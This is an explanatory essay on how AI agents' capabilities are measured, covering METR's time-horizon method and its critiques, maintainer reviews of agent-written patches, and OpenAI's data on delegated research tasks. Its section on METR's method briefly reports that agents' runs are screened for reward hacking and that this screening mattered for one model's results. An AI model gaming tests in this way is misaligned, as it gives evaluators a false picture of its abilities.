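Weak models are often better compared on easier but complete tasks, since a success then means that the model finished something. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a harder network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap between the two models precisely, but both succeeded on some attempts at The Last Ones and failed on others. Testing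 GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models on a network of intermediate difficulty would reveal more about the gap between them than another dozen runs on Zero Energy.

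## Time horizons: success as a function of task length

Item response theory estimates ability on a scale with no natural unit. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, so it can express an agent's ability in minutes or hours. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent's estimated chance of success is 50%, based on a curve fitted to its results.

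*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method because agents soon score near the maximum on individual benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. On METR's scale, GPT-2 (2019) has a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) has a horizon of about 110 minutes.

### How METR measures a horizon

The original study used 170 tasks of very different lengths. One is to pick the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Another takes 56 minutes and involves working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a program to do it. One of the longest takes eight hours and requires a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies on past data.

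To time the tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete them as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) of the successful times. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which each step is a doubling.

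Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People nearly always succeeded on the tasks that take seconds, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a scaffold for each model using a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. The original study used eight runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. For the research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

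METR checks the results for reward hacking before using them. Language models, keyword searches and people reading the records flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. This step can matter more than any other, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

log-odds(p) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the agent's probability of completing it, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory with each task's difficulty fixed at log₂ t, so only h and β need to be estimated. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task.

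### An agent with a four-hour horizon

Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the probability is 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the probability is 23%.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A probability of 80% has log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes. The table shows what happens if the 50% horizon doubles and β stays the same.

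| Human time for the task | Success with a 4-hour horizon | Success with an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 35% |
| 64 hours | 8% | 14% |

The agent would succeed on 15 more four-hour tasks per hundred, and its failures on 15-minute tasks would fall by almost half. Its success rate doesn't double at any task length.

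A β of 0.6 is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.54 to 0.69. Success therefore falls more slowly with task length than it would if an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. With that constant risk, the success rate would be 2^(−t/h), and an agent with a four-hour 50% horizon would complete only 6% of 16-hour tasks instead of 23%. Its 80% horizon would be 77 minutes. The slower decline is probably because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty.

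An employer who wants an agent to work without supervision might care more about a 99% horizon, which in the example would be just over a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 99% at any length.

### What the number doesn't mean

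METR's plot of horizons against release dates is famous and easy to misread. Newsroom America reports that *MIT Technology Review* blamed misreadings on the complexity of the plot's measures. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's developers, starts from a typical headline figure, a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That time is how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent could run for days without finishing anything and have a very short horizon.

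METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task, because a thousand people could do them all in an hour. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem, so nobody can divide up the work in advance.

The 50% is an average over tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be very different. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

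Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across many models. An agent's runs on a task all have the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if its chance of success depended only on the task's length and its runs were independent. A user with a three-hour task would therefore learn more from trying the agent on that task, or a very similar one, than from knowing the agent's time horizon.

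The length METR assigns to a task also depends on whom it times. The professionals it hires have never seen the project before, like a new employee or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. By that ratio, a two-hour task by METR's measure would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The comparison used only a small set of tasks, but the agents' results on them matched what the contractors' times would predict and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A company applying a horizon to its own work should therefore estimate how long a capable outsider would need, which may be much longer than its own staff take.

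The tasks are mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks, which is some evidence that the trend isn't confined to tidy ones.

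### Equal ratios, unequal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as large an improvement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the formula with

log-odds(p) = α − β f(log₂ t),

where α is a model's ability and f is a smooth curve, called a monotone spline, that can rise or stay level but can't fall. All the models share the same f and the same β, and the data determine the shape of f. A fuller version, based on item response theory, also gives each task its own difficulty, which may be above or below the curve. This version allows tasks from one family to be unusually hard or easy together.

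The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so these models succeed almost as often on tasks that take a person half an hour as on tasks that take two minutes.

The 50% horizon can make a small improvement look very large. Suppose an agent completes 50% of two-minute tasks and 47% of half-hour tasks. Its horizon is two minutes. If its success rate rises by three percentage points on both, its horizon becomes 30 minutes, which is almost four doublings on METR's plot. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is a smaller multiple but takes a much larger improvement.

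Nguyen and Fithian tested how well their curve predicted new data by fitting it to about four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest, repeating this until every family had been left out once. They compared it with a straight-line version that had the same β for every model. The straight-line version had beaten METR's published version on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and both of Nguyen and Fithian's new versions beat the straight-line version on all 12.

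Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The horizons of some of these models moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had described this as relatively unlikely, though it called the effect of such changes unclear.

The criticism leaves most of METR's findings intact. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and the curve fits do not use release dates. The correction barely changes the curves for the strongest models. Human time is still a good predictor of difficulty over the whole range.

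Nguyen and Fithian's most surprising result also supports METR. When they plotted each model's ability, α, on a suitable scale, the points were almost identical to METR's published horizons. Their own horizon estimates were further from METR's. METR's plot therefore seems to be a good record of the models' ability on these tasks. It is weaker at converting that ability into human time, especially for the models whose horizons fall in the flat stretch.

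The reanalysis assumes that the tasks represent real software work and that METR measured the human times accurately. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve could become flat or steep again beyond about 30 hours, the length of METR's longest existing tasks. If difficulty hardly rose between, say, 20 and 60 hours, the next modest improvement would look like a large one.

### From one hour to 27

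| Date of report | Tasks | A leading model's 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | About 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | About 7 months, for models since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228 | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.3 months, for models since 2023; 2.9 months, for models since 2024 |
| November 2026 | New, longer tasks added | Up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. Their estimate is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon will be too high, but the ratios between horizons may still be about right.

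The choice of tasks can affect the results. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and revised another 53. The changes were generally meant to fix tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly graded. They also raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new task suite and to random variation between runs. GPT-4's estimate may have changed so much partly because of the flat stretch of difficulty, where small differences in success rates can shift a horizon a long way. As the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations didn't use exactly the same models.

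The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise, but the uncertainty was still large. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new interval ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

The models soon outgrew this suite as well. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its plot, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Suppose, for example, that a very strong agent's horizon depends only on a suite's 20 longest tasks, which take 16 hours each. With β at 0.6, the agent has a horizon of 26 hours if it solves 12 of them and 79 hours if it solves 16. A few broken tasks or cheating runs could easily account for the four-task difference that triples the horizon.

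In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models did much worse on METR's judgement tasks, which were also part of the update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes press reports that models can now finish tasks about a working week long. That is generous, since 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days. If β is still 0.6, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 42% of 40-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about five and a half hours.

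A doubling time of 3.6 months is much shorter than the original seven, but it doesn't show that progress sped up during 2026, because METR had already estimated 2.9 months in January for models released since 2024. The difference between 2.9 and 3.6 doesn't show that progress has slowed either, since the two estimates come from different tasks and different sets of models.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a model would need 2.6 more doublings, which would take until about September 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, or until mid-2028 at seven months. These dates assume that the trend continues and that METR's estimates of human time are right for tasks that almost nobody has timed.

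### Estimated times

In the original study, researchers measured how long people took on 148 of the 169 tasks and estimated the rest. In the January 2026 suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for new models. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too.

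The main reason is probably cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study combined, and easily cost more than a million dollars. If about half the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in that study, getting two successful attempts per task would take roughly twice as many attempts.

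*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much errors in human times affect the results. METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known, even if it comes from a couple of attempts or an educated guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This makes sense because METR's average leaves out people who gave up, and someone who gives up on a task after ten hours would have needed more than ten hours to finish it.

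A systematic error would matter more. If all the times were too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, the true figure for the November results could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. At the current rate of progress, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months' improvement, so the error matters much more to someone deciding what to delegate today than to someone forecasting the next five years.

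The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, but it is robust only to errors that affect short and long tasks by the same factor. Suppose the best agents' true horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If every human time is double its true value, the horizon appears to grow from 2 hours to 32, and the doubling time is still four months. If only the times for the long tasks are doubled, the horizon appears to grow from 1 hour to 32, which is five doublings of 3.2 months each.

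Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where the human times are engineers' estimates. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The researchers suggest that the engineers may have underestimated the times for the easier tasks, which would make older models' horizons look too short and progress look too fast.

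The newest models' horizons could instead be too low if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether this happened.

Errors of this kind could especially affect the November results, because the longest tasks are the most likely to have estimated times and largely determine the newest models' horizons. METR could reduce the problem without timing every task. If individual estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, timing one successful human attempt at each of ten randomly chosen long tasks would show the average error to within a factor of about 1.5. If each task takes 32 hours and half the attempts fail, this would take around 640 hours, a quarter of the time people spent on the tasks in the original study.

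## Expert review and real use: does a pass mean usable work?

Better timings would make time horizons more accurate, but they wouldn't show whether people can use the work, because METR counts a run as a success when it passes a check, usually an automatic one. In 2025, METR had a reason to doubt that passing work is usable. It had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour, but in its own trial, AI tools slowed down experienced open-source programmers, even though many of their tasks took about an hour.

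### Working code that nobody could merge

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the large open-source projects in that trial. One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text by counting visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one even though a computer stores it as several joined together. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 20 minutes to four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. METR graded the agent's work with the tests from the human solutions, which the agent never saw, and the agent passed 38% of the time (±19 points).

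METR's staff then reviewed one randomly chosen run for each of 15 tasks. They asked whether the project could merge the code (add it to the official version) without substantial extra work. Four submissions had passed the tests and 11 had failed. None of the 15 was ready to merge. The table shows how many had each kind of fault.

| Fault | Passed the tests (4) | Failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
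| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the first row, the two groups look much alike, although each submission in the smaller group accounts for 25 points.

Many of these faults are easy to fix, but a submission has to avoid all of them to be ready. METR estimated that the four submissions that passed would take 26 minutes to fix on average, about a third of the time the original programmers needed for a typical task. If that is right, work that scores 0 as a finished product could still save a programmer a lot of time. But the estimate is very rough, and the people who made it had not written the original code.

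Four passing submissions are also too few to show what share of such code is usable. Even if half of it were mergeable, all four would be unmergeable about 6% of the time. And both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors, so they require documentation and formatting that a small team might not care about.

### What maintainers reject

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR next recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches written by agents and either accepted each one or requested changes. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Nobody told the maintainers which patches came from an AI, though they may have guessed some from the style.

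Maintainers can also reject good work. To measure how often this happens, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 25% became 37%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer acceptance rate from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

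The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of the bad patches, the share of good patches in the example would be (0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.32), or 26% instead of 37%. Some of the rejected human patches may also really have fallen short of the projects' current standards, in which case dividing by 0.68 makes the adjusted share too high. The maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections to human work were probably minor.

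Reviewers rejected some patches mainly because they didn't fix the bug properly, or fixed it but broke something else. These are ordinary false passes. Reviewers rejected other patches that worked mainly because the code was badly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. SWE-bench's tests were never meant to detect poor code quality of this kind.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional passes had poor code quality. Test scores alone would therefore overstate the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, so test scores alone would understate its gains. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

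It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The test score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests rejected a valid patch. This error rate is much lower than OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark might suggest, but OpenAI concentrated on tasks that were difficult for its model, and METR didn't choose its 31 patches at random either.

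### Only one attempt

The agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. Human programmers normally revise a patch after review, and the 47 human patches had already made it through that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

Suppose maintainers accept half of an agent's passing patches on first review, then accept 60% of the rest after the agent revises them in response to one comment. They would merge 80% in total. Whether that is a good result depends mostly on how long the extra reviews take. METR suggests comparing how long agents and humans need to produce a finished patch. A project deciding whether to use agents would learn more from that comparison than from a first-round acceptance rate.

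The review differed from normal practice in other ways. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious or let some defects through. But METR made the standard more lenient than a real one by telling them to ignore missing tests, the one fault that all four passing submissions had in the earlier study. The newest model tested came out in September 2025, so maintainers might no longer reject half of the patches that pass.

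### A benchmark with the maintainer's standard built in

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has designed a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can now take correct code for granted and should ask whether it is good. Maintainers can't review every run of every new model, so for FrontierCode they write down their requirements in advance.

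Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how this worked in an earlier version. The agent receives a real problem from an open-source project and works on it alone. Its patch is then graded with hidden tests and a rubric written by a maintainer. The rubric covers whether the code behaves correctly, keeps existing features working, builds cleanly in an acceptable style, and follows the project's conventions. A patch can therefore fix the bug and still lose credit for the reasons METR's maintainers gave.

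FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released on 27 October 2026, also grades changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison.

Cognition chose hard problems, so maintainers would not necessarily reject half of the model's everyday patches. We also can't easily tell how far 49.1% is from a good programmer's work without knowing how human patches would fare under the same rules. METR's acceptance rates for the models would have looked considerably worse without the 68% for human patches.

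A fixed rubric applies the same criteria to every agent, which METR's four maintainers may not have done. But a maintainer who reads a patch can object to a problem nobody foresaw, such as a clever solution that will be hard to update later. It would be worth having maintainers read a random sample of the patches that pass, particularly once developers start training models to meet such rubrics.

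### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Maintainers' standards make the grading more realistic, but someone still has to choose the tasks. A company can avoid this by studying the tasks its employees give to agents at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, does this for the company's own research organisation. The table shows OpenAI's estimates of the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

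| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, an earlier report with the same main title, explained how the company produces such figures. The data came from staff sessions with coding agents rather than a fixed list of tasks, and covered most, but not all, of the staff's use of these agents. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI system, which OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier", judged whether the agent had succeeded. The company sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would take. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

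The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose an agent clearly succeeds on 40 tasks out of 100 and clearly fails on another 40, while the other 20 are unclear. The published success rate would be 50%, but the real one could be anything from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases are probably not random. It is easy to tell whether a broken program runs again and much harder to tell whether an analysis was sound, and METR's judgement tasks suggest that agents are weaker at the second kind of work.

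The rule about intervention has the opposite effect, because the November figures leave out every task that an agent finished with a person's help. According to OpenAI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks between January and July involved at least one intervention. If an agent finishes 20% of such tasks alone, people may be getting finished work from over 40% of them. Interventions can take anywhere from a minute to an afternoon, and when they are short, the unassisted rate can greatly understate how useful an agent is.

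A completed task isn't always valuable, though. Staff whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes reports that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. That 54-point difference is more than twice the improvement in either length band between March and October. A team that mostly writes serving code should expect results much closer to 25% than to the overall average.

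### Success rates when users choose the tasks

OpenAI's 46% looks like an expected task score, but it isn't J(π) on a fixed benchmark, because the mix of tasks changes over time. In a record of real use, the observed rate at time t is

observed rate(t) = Σₖ wₖ(t) × pₖ(t),

where pₖ is the agents' success probability on tasks of kind k, and wₖ is the share of delegated tasks that are of that kind. Users determine the shares, and they change their minds about what to delegate as the agents improve.

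This can make better agents look worse. If a laboratory's researchers delegate mainly routine tasks at first and then, encouraged by the results, start delegating difficult ones, the success rate may fall even though the agents have improved.

| Kind of task | Share in March | Success in March | Share in October | Success in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
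| All delegated tasks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 42% |

The agents have improved on both kinds of task, but their overall success rate has fallen by eight points. If the researchers had kept March's mix of tasks, the October agents would have succeeded 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 20% = 64% of the time. The agents' improvement therefore raised the rate by 14 points, while the harder mix of tasks lowered it by 22.

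A change in the mix of tasks can also raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, whatever their length. If researchers went from delegating only serving code to a mix with 39% monitoring, the success rate would rise from 25% to 46%. This could account for part of the actual increase. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, and it found that research and infrastructure code was the main use of agents in January, but that other uses had increased notably by August, especially technical help and monitoring. However, models also improved a lot on fixed tasks in 2026, so a different mix is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

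Separating the tasks by length helps with one such change, which is that people delegate more long tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take an experienced human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in 2026. A single average over all tasks would tend to fall as people delegated more of these. Comparing two-to-four-hour tasks only with each other mostly avoids this problem, but the kind of work within that band can still change.

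People also decide what to delegate by how much of their time an attempt takes. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and writing the request and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If a failed attempt does no other harm, delegating saves time on average whenever the chance of success is above 20/180, or about 11%, so it makes sense to delegate many tasks that will probably fail. Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% triples the average time saved per attempt, from about 21 minutes to about 63. If checking became quicker, it would make sense to delegate even less promising tasks, and the success rate could fall even though researchers were saving more time.

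OpenAI could get closer to measuring J(π) by saving a random sample of March tasks, with the files as they were then, and giving the same tasks to the October agents. Some tasks would be hard to recreate, such as watching a training run that ended months ago. But even a sample limited to programming and analysis would show how much of the increase came from the agents.

### Are the benchmarks inflated?

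OpenAI's figures are far below what METR's time horizons might suggest. METR's horizon of 27 hours for the best public models, with a β of 0.6, implies a success rate of about 88% on tasks near the middle of the two-to-four-hour band, whereas OpenAI measured 46%.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons predicted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected, because designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and these are more clear-cut than real work. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon in real use is growing much more slowly than forecast.

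OpenAI's four figures give some idea of how strong this argument is. The table shows the result of fitting METR's formula to them, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands on a logarithmic scale.

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At the 50% level, the horizon is about a twelfth of METR's and grows only somewhat more slowly than METR's, which doubles every 3.6 months. At 80%, it hardly grows. Someone could use the same data to argue for rapid progress or near-stagnation. The 50% figures are more reliable, because the 80% ones extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. Researchers may also have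 delegated different tasks in October, which could distort all these figures.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. A researcher might leave out essential information, ask for something that turns out not to work, or lose interest halfway through. Suppose 19% of requests fail for such reasons. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours on the remaining tasks would have an overall 80% horizon of about 10 minutes, down from five and a half hours. Impossible tasks, which Naam includes among the objections in an addendum, could account for a large part of the 33-fold gap. They can't plausibly account for the gap at 50%, because about half of all requests would have to be impossible.

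A better explanation for that gap may be that the two scales measure different people's time. METR times skilled outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a 2.2-hour task on its scale could take 11 to 40 hours on METR's, a range that includes 27 hours. This difference could explain the whole gap even if METR measured everything correctly, though OpenAI may have meant someone less familiar with the code.

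Agents also face different conditions in real use than in METR's tasks, which come with full instructions and a definite success criterion. A researcher may leave half of the requirements unstated because a colleague would know them, and then correct the agent when it guesses wrong. After that correction, the task no longer counts as completed without intervention.

Other definitions of success produce very different figures for similar work. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so this is compatible with completing 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to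 The Rundown AI, "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index behind the estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. This 26% can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's 46%.

However, the critics can point to METR's own maintainer study, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's fitted 50% horizon on SWE-bench was about 50 minutes when the tests determined success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. The tasks and patches were the same, so the roughly sixfold difference came from the standard of success alone. Both estimates are imprecise because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length. The 8-minute figure also seems to be based on the maintainers' unadjusted decisions, and their tendency to reject a third of human patches would shorten any agent's horizon. METR considers the size of the tests'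 overstatement much better established than any difference in growth rate.

The critics seem right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish a day's work unsupervised. Their claim that the charts are wrong is less convincing, because METR never measured success on work that researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI could test how much of the gap comes from familiarity with the code by having skilled newcomers attempt a random sample of the delegated tasks. If the newcomers took ten times as long as estimated, the two scales would roughly agree. If they took about as long as estimated, most of the gap would have to come from easier benchmark tasks, clearer instructions or more lenient grading.
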